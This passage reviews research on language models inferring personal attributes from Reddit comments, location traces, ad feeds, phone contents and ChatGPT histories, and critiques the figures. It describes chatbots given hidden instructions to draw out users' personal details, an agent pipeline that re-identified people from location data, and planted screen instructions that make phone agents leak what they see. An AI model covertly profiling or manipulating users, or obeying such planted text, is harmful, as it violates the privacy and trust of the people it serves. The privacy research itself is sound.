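A guess is right if it matches the person's true value. The prefix and suffix are the same for everybody, so all the information about the person comes from *t*. In Staab and colleagues' prompt, the model plays an expert investigator in a guessing game. It must reason step by step, then give three guesses for each attribute, in order. For sex, relationship status (four options), income (five) and education (six), it chooses from a list. It answers freely for the rest.

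Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the guesser's goal as the largest expected number of matches across all people and attributes. An experiment can only count the cases where researchers have an answer to compare with:

accuracy = right guesses ÷ guesses with an accepted answer

Much depends on which cases have an accepted answer and who supplied it.

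### GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, an average of 11 per profile. They tested how well nine models could guess eight personal attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the accepted answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

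The table gives GPT-4's results. The counts and the last column (explained in the discussion of difficulty below) come from adding up the study's breakdown of its labels.

| Attribute | Profiles scored, out of 520 | First guess right | Stated or nearly stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 81% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 85% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 90% |
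| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 60% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 73% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 93% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 85% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 78% |

The scoring was fairly strict. A guessed age had to be within five years, and an answer less specific than the accepted one, such as "Ohio" for Cleveland, did not count. The income figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 40 answers, 25 of them correct.

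Two of the researchers had spent 112 hours labelling the same profiles, about 13 minutes per profile. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. At $20 an hour the human work would have cost about $2,250, so the study describes the model as 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. Without running eight requests at once, it would have been nearer 30 times faster. The lower cost is more important, because it allows profiling on a scale that nobody would pay human investigators to attempt. At under four cents a profile, it would cost roughly $60,000 to profile all 1.6 million users in the pool from which the sample came, if their comments were of similar length.

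### Population statistics without training data

Someone could look up a fact like the hook turn, but many guesses depend on knowing which attributes tend to occur together in a population. Staab and colleagues tested this separately, using 2018 census records of New York residents born outside the United States. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about each person and had it guess another. For example, it guessed place of birth from the person's area, income and citizenship status. In other tests, it guessed race, education, income or sex.

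The researchers compared GPT-4 with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, which they trained separately for each target on about 100,000 records. On 1,000 other records, GPT-4 did better on all five targets than always guessing the most common answer. It nearly matched the trained classifiers on place of birth, income and sex, but not on race or education. The researchers had picked input facts from which a trained classifier could learn something, so the test leaves out cases with no pattern to find. The results still support their main point that someone using an off-the-shelf model may lose little accuracy by not collecting training data.

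GPT-4 also guessed sex accurately from tweets. The organizers of PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, had published 100 tweets from each of 3,000 authors, half of them men and half women. GPT-4 guessed the sex of 1,900 of these authors and was right for 90.2%. The best entry in the 2018 competition, a specialized model trained on the published tweets, had reached 82.2%, but on a separate group of authors, so the comparison is approximate. The 90.2% is more useful than the 97.8% from Reddit because it covers every author in the sample, not only those whose sex a human reader could tell.

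### What the 85.5% measures

The 85.5% figure is GPT-4's accuracy on a selected sample, so it can't be read as the chance that the model correctly guesses a given fact about a given person. Staab and colleagues used only comments from 381 forums that they considered likely to contain personal details, including forums for particular cities, professions, wedding planning and divorce. The model did not see the forum names, but people in a divorce forum tend to write about their marriages. The researchers also told labellers to assemble profiles containing personal information, so the sample may have left out users who revealed none.

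The third filter was that the study scored only the attributes its labellers could infer with confidence. The 520 people and eight attributes gave 4,160 possible answers. The labellers found 1,184, and the study scored the 1,066 of which they were at least "quite certain", or 26% of the total. GPT-4 matched 912 of those. Its accuracy on the other 74% is unknown. Only 74 people had a scored occupation, and GPT-4 matched the labellers on 53 of them, or 10% of the sample. The true share of jobs it guessed correctly could be much higher, but the study doesn't show how often the prompt would be right about a random user.

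Including sex also raises average accuracy, because it makes up about a quarter of the scored answers and has only two options. Without it, accuracy is 81%.

Human labellers inferred the accepted answers from the Reddit comments, without asking the users themselves. They could see the forum names and used a search engine for harder cases. Two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes they both labelled. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were due to doubtful labels. But two labellers can make the same mistake, and if the model makes it too, its guess is counted as correct.

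Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, give a rough idea of how often human readers guess wrong. They created 300 fictional people and had language models write forum comments as those people, without stating their attributes outright. The dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments, which volunteers could barely tell from real ones. The researchers checked the human labels against each character's known attributes and found that 83% were correct. If labels for Reddit comments had a similar error rate, about one accepted answer in six would be wrong, though real people often state things more plainly, which would make the labels more reliable.

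SynthPAI then keeps only the human labels that match the character's profile. This removes wrong labels, but it also means the test includes only attributes that a human reader identified correctly.

### Plain statements and subtle clues

The labellers rated how hard each attribute was to extract, from 1 to 5. At level 1, the writer states it, as in "I am 19 years old". At level 2, it follows almost directly from what they wrote, such as a mention of "my wife". Level 3 takes some reasoning, such as working out an age from the year a person finished school. Level 4 needs a web search, for example for the name of a local ice cream shop, and level 5 needs both a search and a lot of thought.

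Of the 1,066 scored answers, 78% were at levels 1 and 2, as were 149 of the 165 answers about relationship status. The 91.5% accuracy in the table for relationship status therefore mostly measures whether GPT-4 notices a mention of a spouse or partner, which any patient reader would also notice. These users had more or less disclosed the fact, though not all in one place or with the expectation that someone would build a profile from it. For occupation, only five scored answers depended on subtler clues, so the study provides almost no evidence about inferring a job that a person has not mentioned.

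Yet GPT-4 did only slightly worse when the clues were subtle. When the study's figures for location, age, occupation, place of birth and income are combined, GPT-4 was right on 82% of the answers at levels 1 and 2 and on 79% of those at levels 3 to 5. It did better at level 4 than at level 3, probably because a large model already contains much of the information a person would have to look up. Nearly two thirds of the answers at levels 3 to 5 were locations, so the evidence that a model can work out what people never said is good for where they live but much weaker for the other attributes.

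### Newer models

The highest accuracy has not risen since 2023 on the tests that allow a comparison. Yan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two synthetic datasets that earlier researchers had used with GPT-4, and on a new set of real Reddit comments.

| Test data | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 synthetic comments | 73.7% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
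| SynthPAI | 76% | 70.6% | 67.5% |
| Real Reddit comments (two different sets) | 85.5% | 78.6% | 72.9% |

The declines are weak evidence that newer models are worse. In the first row, GPT-4 also saw the question each comment was answering. In the last row, every percentage Yan and colleagues report is a multiple of one seventieth, so their Reddit set probably has about 70 answers. A set of that size would have a margin of error of around ten points.

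Differences in scoring can affect results more than differences between models. Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the comments in SynthPAI with a simple prompt and report a score of 88.7%, 18 points above the figure from Yan and colleagues. Khan's team used a filtered set of 700 answers and a more lenient rule, under which an age range counts if it contains the true age and a location can count if the wider region is right. AutoProfiler, a more elaborate system from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) that divides the work among several model agents, did no better, scoring 88.3% on the same set.

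Small models have become better at guessing personal attributes. On SynthPAI, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 44.9%, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 scored 54.5%. Both can run on a single good graphics card, so people can use them without sending the text to a company that might object. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models usually do better than smaller ones of the same family, but that Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 beat Alibaba's larger Qwen3.

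The most convincing newer result comes from a dataset called PANDORA, because the users stated their own age and sex and no human reader had to infer them. Khan and colleagues selected 208 Reddit users who displayed both in the tag beside their username, and removed comments that directly disclosed either. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 92.1% across the two attributes and 93.8% for sex. However, the rule for scoring age guesses was lenient, and these users had written an average of 450 comments each, 40 times as many as the people in the original study.

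The results look much weaker when models get less text and it was not selected for personal content. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) used podcast transcripts in *SPARC*. They gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, about 200 words from one speaker and some remarks by another, and asked how likely it was that the two were of the same sex or age group. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, the error rate for speakers from different episodes was 37.7% for sex and, for age, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These error rates may be partly due to the test itself, because comparing two people is harder than describing one and software had assigned most of the labels from the speakers' voices. Human listeners agreed with its age labels only 64% of the time. Even so, a page of ordinary talk seems to reveal little about the speaker unless it contains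 a telling detail.

Occupation remains difficult to infer. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama on 50 tweets per user. Gemini did best, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek were less accurate with narrow job categories than with broad ones.

Many papers mention this risk, but little research addresses it. *Position* (2025), a survey-based argument that privacy research concentrates too much on memorized training data, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with indirect attribute inference, and much of that concerned older methods. The accuracy figures above also come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on a different task, naming the username behind a single Reddit comment without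 web search or a list of candidates. Their success varied widely among 32 forums. When a model names the right username, someone trying to infer the person's attributes can use everything else the person has posted under it.

### Chatbots that ask for the clues

A model that reads old comments is limited to what people happened to write, but a chatbot can ask questions to learn more. Staab and colleagues describe a chatbot with a public task, such as planning a trip, and a hidden task of learning about the user. In each round, the model writes a private note on what it has inferred so far, then a friendly reply designed to get the user to reveal more.

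For ethical reasons, the experiment used no human participants. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users in 224 conversations based on 20 invented profiles. The chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall, 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. In one conversation, the user was a software engineer in Zurich. The chatbot posed as a Canadian and talked about winter until the user mentioned fondue and mulled wine, which narrowed the location to a mountainous part of Europe. It also took shovelling snow from a driveway as a hint that the user was male. That guess was correct, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for a woman who shovels her own driveway.

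Staab and colleagues consider these results similar to GPT-4's performance on Reddit. That comparison is generous, since GPT-4 scored 86.2%, 78.3% and 97.8% there on the same three attributes. It is also unclear whether the simulation makes the attributes easier or harder to infer than they would be with real people. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal the three facts openly, as a careless person might, but also to make their replies strongly reflect their profiles, which a cautious person would avoid. And when one model plays both sides, it is guessing from text that reflects its own associations about how, for example, an engineer in Zurich talks.

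In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could get real people to disclose personal data, but not whether the models could infer it. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots built on three freely available models. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, and others had instructions to collect personal data. More than 90% of the people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed some personal data, compared with 24% of those who were asked to fill in a voluntary form before chatting.

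The chatbots that asked for personal details outright, or after answering a question, collected the most. They also made people suspicious. Of 40 participants who the researchers found had given false details, 33 had talked to one of these chatbots and only four to a version that offered sympathy and shared stories. That version collected less, but participants saw little more risk in it than in an ordinary chatbot.

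In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 84 people in China talk to chatbots with a hidden aim of obtaining a particular kind of information, such as finances or health. One tactic was to make a false assumption about the user's budget and wait for a correction. Chatbots using such tactics obtained the target information in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for a chatbot with the same aim but no tactics. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives that baseline as 32.7%, and the researchers did not verify what people told the chatbots. Participants in both experiments disclosed the information themselves, so these studies did not test whether a chatbot can infer what a real person declines to tell it, as GPT-4 did with the invented users.

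## Can a language model also read app, location and advertising records?

Much of the data behind the older findings contains no prose. A location log, for example, lists times and coordinates. Little of a language model's training text links particular coordinates to a kind of person, but a great deal of it is about gyms, churches and primary schools. Researchers therefore turn the record into words first, so that the model can reason about it much as it does about a Reddit comment.

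### From coordinates to a diary

*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* uses a week of location records from 5,000 residents of Shenzhen and shows the usual first steps in processing such data. Software merges consecutive points within 150 metres of an anchor point into a single "stay". It then looks for the nearest shop, office or other listed place within 50 metres, and in Shenzhen it found one for 90.8% of stays.

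The times of location records can also reveal where someone lives and works. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, divide the map into small cells and find the ones where a phone spends the most time. A cell where the phone is often present at night and on weekends is probably home, and one where it is often present during working hours is probably work.

*HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) writes the stays out as a diary. One entry records that on a Monday, from 09:10 to 10:14, the person was at a place called Bear Wire, which the data associates with work, services and dropping someone off. Weekly figures follow, such as the average number of activities on weekdays and weekends. Following the prompt, the model first lists the facts, then describes the person's routine and spending, and then guesses the attribute. For income, it rates five clues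 from 1 to 10, including how expensive the shops are and how affluent the neighbourhoods are, and then picks a bracket.

Any mistake in the conversion carries through to the guess. Someone who lives above a bar may appear in the diary as a regular customer, and the model cannot detect the error because its input does not include the coordinates.

### Movement without training data

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 people with two small models that anyone can download.

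| Attribute | Options | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25% |
| Income | 6 | 29.3% | 28.5% | 17% |
| Education | 5 | 25.4% | 23.8% | 20% |

The paper doesn't report how often the most common answer would be right, so the education result may be no better than giving everyone the same label. It does include a transformer classifier trained on labelled people in the same data. The classifier's accuracy ranged from about 41% to 68%, depending on the attribute and the amount of training data. Even its lowest accuracy was 12 points above the best zero-shot result for income and 16 points above the best for education. Xie and colleagues call their method competitive, but that could be true only for age.

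The three-step reasoning also contributed very little. Mistral's accuracy on income fell from 29.3% to 28.9% without the first step, and to 29.0% without the second step. In a sample of this size, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the 6,000 people are simulated, although the abstract describes the data as real-world. They come from a set of 200,000 simulated residents of Los Angeles that Stanford, He and colleagues created for research on detecting unusual movements (*NUMOSIM*, 2024). A model trained on a national travel survey generated a schedule of activities from each simulated person's demographic details. A separate procedure then chose places to match the schedule, using facts such as average commuting times and distances travelled. Stanford and colleagues do not list income among the facts this procedure used. If income played no part,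 rich simulated people are no more likely than poor ones to visit expensive shops, and some of the clues in the income prompt are noise. Real diaries might then reveal more than this test suggests, but they might also reveal less, because real routines are messier than simulated ones.

The best available figures for real movement still come from trained classifiers, whose results in Seattle and Shenzhen were modest for most attributes. Uğurel and colleagues add that a model trained in one region often fails in another with a different layout and customs. A zero-shot model might avoid this problem because it is not fitted to any one city, but *HiCoTraj* does not test this because it covers only Los Angeles.

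### Advertisements as a record of the viewer

The ads a person sees also form a digital trace. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used data from 891 Australian Facebook users who had installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads in their feed between 2021 and 2023. Their answers to a questionnaire served as the ground truth.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote a caption for each of 435,314 ads and listed the product category and any brands or places it could identify. It then read the descriptions from one browsing session, about seven ads on average, guessed six attributes of the user and wrote a short explanation. Finally, it read all the explanations for one user in order and made an overall guess.

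Chen, Tag and colleagues compare the overall guesses with giving every user the most common answer in the Australian population. But the volunteers were far from typical Australians. Only 28 of the 891 preferred the Liberal–National coalition, the population's most common choice, so guessing it for everyone was right just 3.1% of the time. The third column below uses a harder test, the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from the paper's counts.

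| Attribute (options) | Most common in population | Most common among volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 36.5% | 63.5% | 74.9% |
| Age group (7) | 20.8% | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Employment (3) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Education (3) | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Party (5) | 3.1% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| Income bracket (12) | 9.3% | 16.5% | 9.1% |

By this standard, the ads are informative about age and gender but much less so about the other attributes. The gain for party shrinks from 37 points to about three, though the ads still carry some political signal. When F1 is averaged over the five options with equal weight, Gemini scores 0.24, compared with 0.11 for labelling everyone a Labor supporter, so it identified at least some supporters of other parties. For income, Gemini picked the correct bracket less often than if it had always chosen the volunteers' most common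 one, although it missed by slightly fewer brackets on average than the population guess did.

Models can infer little from a single session. Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right in 59.1% of sessions and party in 35.1%. Newer models did better on gender in a smaller test of 100 sessions, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76%, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and an average of 74% for six human judges. On employment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% and the humans 38%. No model in this test exceeded 32% on party. Gaps of a few points are not meaningful with only 100 sessions, but the choice of model clearly matters.

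The paper does not compare the language model with a trained classifier, but in one respect the model was already relying on trained systems, because Facebook chooses which ads to show using systems that learn from the behaviour of an enormous number of users. Anyone who reads the ads a person is shown gets part of what those systems have learned, without access to the underlying data. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, removed options that let advertisers target people by political belief, religion, sexual orientation or interest in health causes. Ads can still be divided along these lines if the delivery system detects that certain groups click on certain ads. An ad blocker or coupon finder with permission to read web pages could collect the same ads as the research plugin did.

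### The contents of a phone

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested models on data from real phones. They built an app called PRIVA-SEE and paid 465 American adults to run it. The app collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, ten photos and the phone's current location. It did not collect past locations, call logs or app use.

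Software turned the GPS position into a street address and reduced each contact to a name, an area code and an organization. Two of Meta's Llama models, one for text and one for images, then drafted inferences about topics such as health, politics and relationships. A last step picked the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and the participant rated them.

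Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The rest fell in between. The 48.8% is close to a measure of precision. Recall is unknown because the system selected what to mention and nobody counted the facts it missed.

Many of the accurate statements needed little inference. One participant's calendar had the entry "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and the model concluded that this person took the drug for ADHD. It also extracted a policy number from a photo of an insurance card. Other statements needed more inference. One user had a contact at a paediatric genetics clinic, and the model concluded that the user, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition. About 24% of the inferences were about "the user or someone close", and these are easier to get right than claims about one person.

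Income was the most common source of error, accounting for a third of the inaccuracies participants described in the model's inferences or reasoning. A typical mistake was assuming that someone living in a rich area was rich. Such errors may have been more common in this sample because 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans generally. The model also inferred ethnicity and religion from the make-up of neighbourhoods, correctly guessing that one user was Hispanic and another was a Latter-day Saint. But this method misclassifies anyone who differs from most of their neighbours.

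Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, were right 24.4% of the time about gender and age bracket. They conclude that PRIVA-SEE often does better than the existing advertising industry. The comparison is unfair to the brokers because they had to answer the same question about everybody, while PRIVA-SEE could choose its five most promising statements about each person. The study did not test a trained classifier. Radway and colleagues describe PRIVA-SEE's accuracy as a lower bound because a large company would have more data and computing power. Such a company could surely infer more, but its accuracy might well be lower if it needed one particular fact about every user.

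Regressions on Likes or call counts could not use photographs, but newer models can. *Position* recounts that in April 2025 people began uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, and the new o3 and o4-mini models often named the place correctly. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 image-reading models on 36 private attributes and found that reasoning, which can link details across several pictures, creates more of the risk than perception alone. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that links details across a person's images to profile their health, social attributes and psychological traits. In PRIVA-SEE, participants rated 52.9% of inferences accurate when the model's reasoning cited a screenshot. Screenshots often contain plain text, whereas ordinary scenes leave more room for mistakes about whom they concern. For example, the model inferred from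 photos of someone beside a horse that the user might own or ride one, but the person was the user's daughter.

### Better accuracy or less work?

None of these three studies shows a language model outperforming a trained classifier on the same people and records. In the only direct comparison, *HiCoTraj*, the classifier performed better. General models have come closest on census records, where GPT-4 nearly matched trained classifiers on three of five attributes.

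A language model is most likely to add accuracy when a record contains meaning that counts leave out. The classifiers in the MIT phone study could use the number of people someone called, but not the fact that one of them worked at a rheumatology clinic. A model can also prepare data for another system. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025) used one to sort locations into types of place for stress-recognition software, and achieved a 6% improvement over the best earlier GPS-only method. Part of that gain may come from the project's new way of encoding locations.

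Language models remain largely untested on app lists and call logs. The nearest evidence is *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which used patterns in encrypted internet traffic to identify the specialized AI agents a person was using, then had a model guess the person's broad occupational group. Someone who often uses a disease-diagnosis agent, for example, may be a doctor. The test had only 49 real participants. Language models should work well with lists of ordinary apps, because their training data will include text about Tinder and period trackers. Hourly call counts look less promising, because the useful patterns in them are statistical and few people write about those patterns.

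The saving in labour is much clearer. Malmi and Weber needed thousands of people with known attributes before they could predict anyone's gender from apps. The advertisement study used its questionnaires only to check the answers, so someone willing to skip that check could have made the same predictions without them.

Thees and colleagues used a language model for re-identification, which means linking supposedly anonymous data to a named person. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and work addresses. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out the two addresses and checked a national register to see how many households shared the home building. They then searched directories, company websites and social media for a name. The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, at an average of $2.24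 and 17 minutes per attempt. When the researchers searched manually, they found only 25 of the 43 to be identifiable.

In 2007, a researcher named Krumm used hand-written rules and a telephone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS records. Some of the improvement since then must come from having more personal information online, and some may come from using simulated traces that are tidier than real ones. The researchers did not time a human analyst on the same cases, so the exact time saved is unknown.

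### Agents that can open everything

An ordinary app needs separate permissions to read a phone's contacts, photos, calendar and location. An agent that operates the phone for its user often works from screenshots, so it can see whatever any app displays. *PriMobiBench* (2026) points out that these screenshots include details irrelevant to the task, such as app icons and the status bar, which a model could combine over time into a profile. The company running the model may also receive the screenshots. *CAPED* (2026) describes how outsiders can plant instructions on a screen to make an agent leak what it has seen.

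Such access matters because text and traces can each help interpret the other. A phone that is at a medical building every Thursday might belong to a patient, a receptionist or a taxi driver. A calendar entry reading "counselling" makes a patient much more likely, while a message about swapping shifts makes a receptionist more likely. Similarly, an oncology appointment in a shared family calendar could be anyone's, but the location log shows whether this phone's owner went. In PRIVA-SEE, 11.9% of the inaccuracies involved a fact that was true of someone else, and an agent with both kinds of record could correct some of them.

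An agent with access to an online account may also be able to read years of messages, searches and viewing records. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares searches and viewing records with chats from the same people. It is still uncertain how much more accurate a profile combining all these records would be, and *PriMobiBench* notes that researchers have not systematically measured the risk for phone agents. Users don't have to be tricked into giving an agent access to personal records, because ordinary tasks require it. Someone who asks an agent to find a free afternoon and book a nearby dentist has to let it see their calendar and address, which are enough to start a profile.

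## Do real chat histories reveal as much as search histories?

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, by Zaman and Garimella of Rutgers University, is the most direct test of whether the older finding applies to chatbots. They obtained the complete chat histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users, meaning every message they had sent to the chatbot. Of these users, 456 were in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They were recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and donated their histories in February 2026. Participants reported their age and country, and Clickworker's records gave their gender. The study avoids two weaknesses of the Reddit results because nobody picked the text for its personal content and no human reader had to infer the right answers.

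The histories are long, with a median of 75 conversations and 427 messages per person, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which used the same donated chats to study health disclosures.

### What people tell ChatGPT outright

Before testing what a model could infer, Zaman and Garimella measured what people had disclosed. They used Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to check all 1,242,109 messages in the donated histories for personal information. It flagged 34.5% of them. A quarter of the flagged messages were about work or education, 19% about habits and lifestyle, 12% about mood or personality and 11% about location. Family and relationships accounted for 4%, religion for 3%, ethnicity and citizenship for 2% and sexual orientation for 0.1%. The mix varied by country. Mood or personality made up 17% of the flagged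 messages from Brazil but only 5% of those from Nigeria, where location was the largest category, at 19%.

The overall rate is probably too high. Llama's instructions for sorting messages were to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly say otherwise, so a question on behalf of a sick friend could count as a disclosure about the user. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the median user first discloses something 14% of the way through their history. In a history of 427 messages, about the first 60 would contain no personal information, which is very unlikely if one message in three contains some. Perhaps a minority of heavy users do most of the disclosing, or perhaps the two figures count different things.

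Such counts depend heavily on how health data is defined and whether messages or conversations are counted. Zaman and Garimella's two health categories cover about 2% of all messages. Zaman and Hoque, who also counted diet, exercise and sleep, found personal health data in 21% of conversations, which average about six messages each.

### Guessing from what is left

Zaman and Garimella then tested whether redaction, the removal of names, places and other explicit identifiers from text, protects people from inference. They used Llama 3.3 to check every message and filter out those in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. The model's instructions included "I am a single mom of two" as an example to reject and "How do I pay my loan?" as one to keep.

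The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket, first from the earliest 5% of the remaining messages, then from the earliest 10%, 15% and so on up to the whole history. It wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer and made about 63,000 guesses in all. It chose from two genders and four age brackets but could name any country. The table gives weighted F1 and accuracy for whole histories.

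| Attribute | F1: most common answer | F1: trained classifier | F1: Llama 3.3 | Accuracy: most common answer | Accuracy: Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

For country, the F1 score is higher than the accuracy because Llama sometimes guessed countries outside the four. If it placed a Nigerian in the United States, that lowered recall for Nigeria but did not lower precision for any of the four countries. A wrong guess of India would also have lowered precision for India.

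The trained classifier was a weak baseline for predicting country. It scored 0.52, but a program that labelled everyone who wrote in Portuguese as Brazilian and everyone else as Indian would score 0.49 if all the Brazilians, and nobody else, wrote in Portuguese. The classifier used word frequencies, topics and measures of style such as sentence length, but it was trained on only about 850 people in each round. Llama still scored much higher on country, even though the classifier only had to choose among four countries. On age, Llama scored just 0.03 higher.

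We can roughly compare the gender result with the one for Likes. Llama identified 50% of the women and 89% of the men. If we again assume two equal bell curves, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.81, or 0.85 without the 32 people for whom it gave no usable answer. The AUC for Likes was 0.93. The populations and methods differ, but a model not trained for this task seems to have extracted less information about gender from the filtered chats than a fitted regression did from Likes.

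Most of the information about gender came early. After 5% of a history, about 21 messages for the median user, Llama identified gender correctly for 73% of people, and the rest of the history raised that to only 76%. Accuracy rose more for country, from 59% to 81%, and for age, from 43% to 52%.

The paper describes country and gender as "stably identified within the first 5%" of a history. That figure is the median for only the users whom the model ended up classifying correctly, so a program that called everybody a man would also have a median of 5%.

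More text did not always help. Llama placed 94% of the Brazilians correctly from a quarter of their history but only 81% from all of it. This decline is hard to reconcile with Zaman and Garimella's view that no other clue can override Portuguese. Accuracy may have fallen because English text about software and work builds up over time and outweighs the Portuguese.

### Chats beside searches

Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing records for 212 of the Indian users. These users had answered further questions about their religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 general election. Llama guessed from each kind of record separately, with the following weighted F1 scores:

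| Attribute (options) | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket (4) | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education (3) | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Vote (3) | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gender (2) | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Religion (4) | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |
| Monthly income (4) | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |

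By this measure, chats reveal about as much as searches. Chats better predict age, education and voting, while search records better predict gender, religion and income. Most gaps between chats and the best search record are small. In a group of 212, a difference of 0.05 corresponds to roughly ten people, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

YouTube searches have a larger lead on religion because people searched for instructions on Muslim prayer or the text of a Hindu hymn, which comes close to stating their religion. The chat score of 0.71 may mean very little. The paper does not report the religious mix of the group, but if about 80% were Hindu, as in India, answering "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71.

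The gender score of 0.88 is less striking than it looks because 174 of the 212 users were men. Guessing that everyone was a man would be right for 82% of users and give an F1 of 0.74, the average of 0.90 for men and 0 for women, weighted by group size. Using the chats, Llama was right for 89% of users and identified 20 of the 38 women. Using Google searches, it identified 23 women, so the higher gender score for searches comes from identifying three more women.

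In the full study, the gender score from chats was 0.76. The smaller group had a larger share of men, which would have raised the score to about 0.83 even if Llama's error rates for men and women had stayed the same. The rest of the improvement came mainly from Llama identifying 97% of the men, up from 89%. Its success with women hardly changed.

The comparison probably understates what a complete chat history reveals, because Zaman and Garimella removed self-descriptions from the chats but describe no such step for the searches. In one donated message, the user names the computer science degree they are taking, so no model is needed to infer their level of education. The researchers also did not combine the four records, so the study cannot show how much more accurate a joint profile would be.

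### Whom the model misreads

Llama classified 181 of the 360 women in the full study as women and 165 as men, and gave no usable answer for the other 14. It misclassified only 56 of the 697 men as women. Its accuracy also varied by age. It placed 69% of people aged 18 to 24 in the right bracket, but only 35% of those aged 35 to 44 and none of the 59 aged 45 or over.

Llama correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indians, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. According to the paper's introduction, it mistook roughly a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, but the paper's own counts rule this out. Llama got the country wrong for 51 Nigerians and 89 Pakistanis, but it named the United States or Britain only 113 times among all 1,057 users, so it must have given some other answer for at least 27 of these 140 people.

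Llama probably placed many of these people in India. Its precision for India was 0.88, which implies that it placed about 60 people from other countries there. The paper does not break them down by nationality, but Pakistanis seem the most likely group, because Urdu and Hindi look similar when typed in Latin letters. Still, Llama's guesses did skew towards the United States and Britain. When it named a country outside the four, it chose one of those two 91% of the time.

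### How a stereotype produces both right and wrong guesses

To understand the errors, Zaman and Garimella sorted 600 of Llama's written explanations by theme. Four assumptions recurred: that people who asked about programming, engineering or finance were men, that people with advanced technical skills were in the West, that fluent English speakers were in the United States, and that people who used modern software or informal language were young. For example, Llama placed one user over 45, who discussed 3D modelling software, in a younger age bracket.

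Such assumptions can also produce correct guesses. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users who ask about Linux are men. A model that assumes all 100 are men is right 80% of the time and mislabels all 20 women. Likewise, searches about engineering exams and cricket often led to a correct guess of "male", but a woman who looked up motorcycles or whiskey could get the same label.

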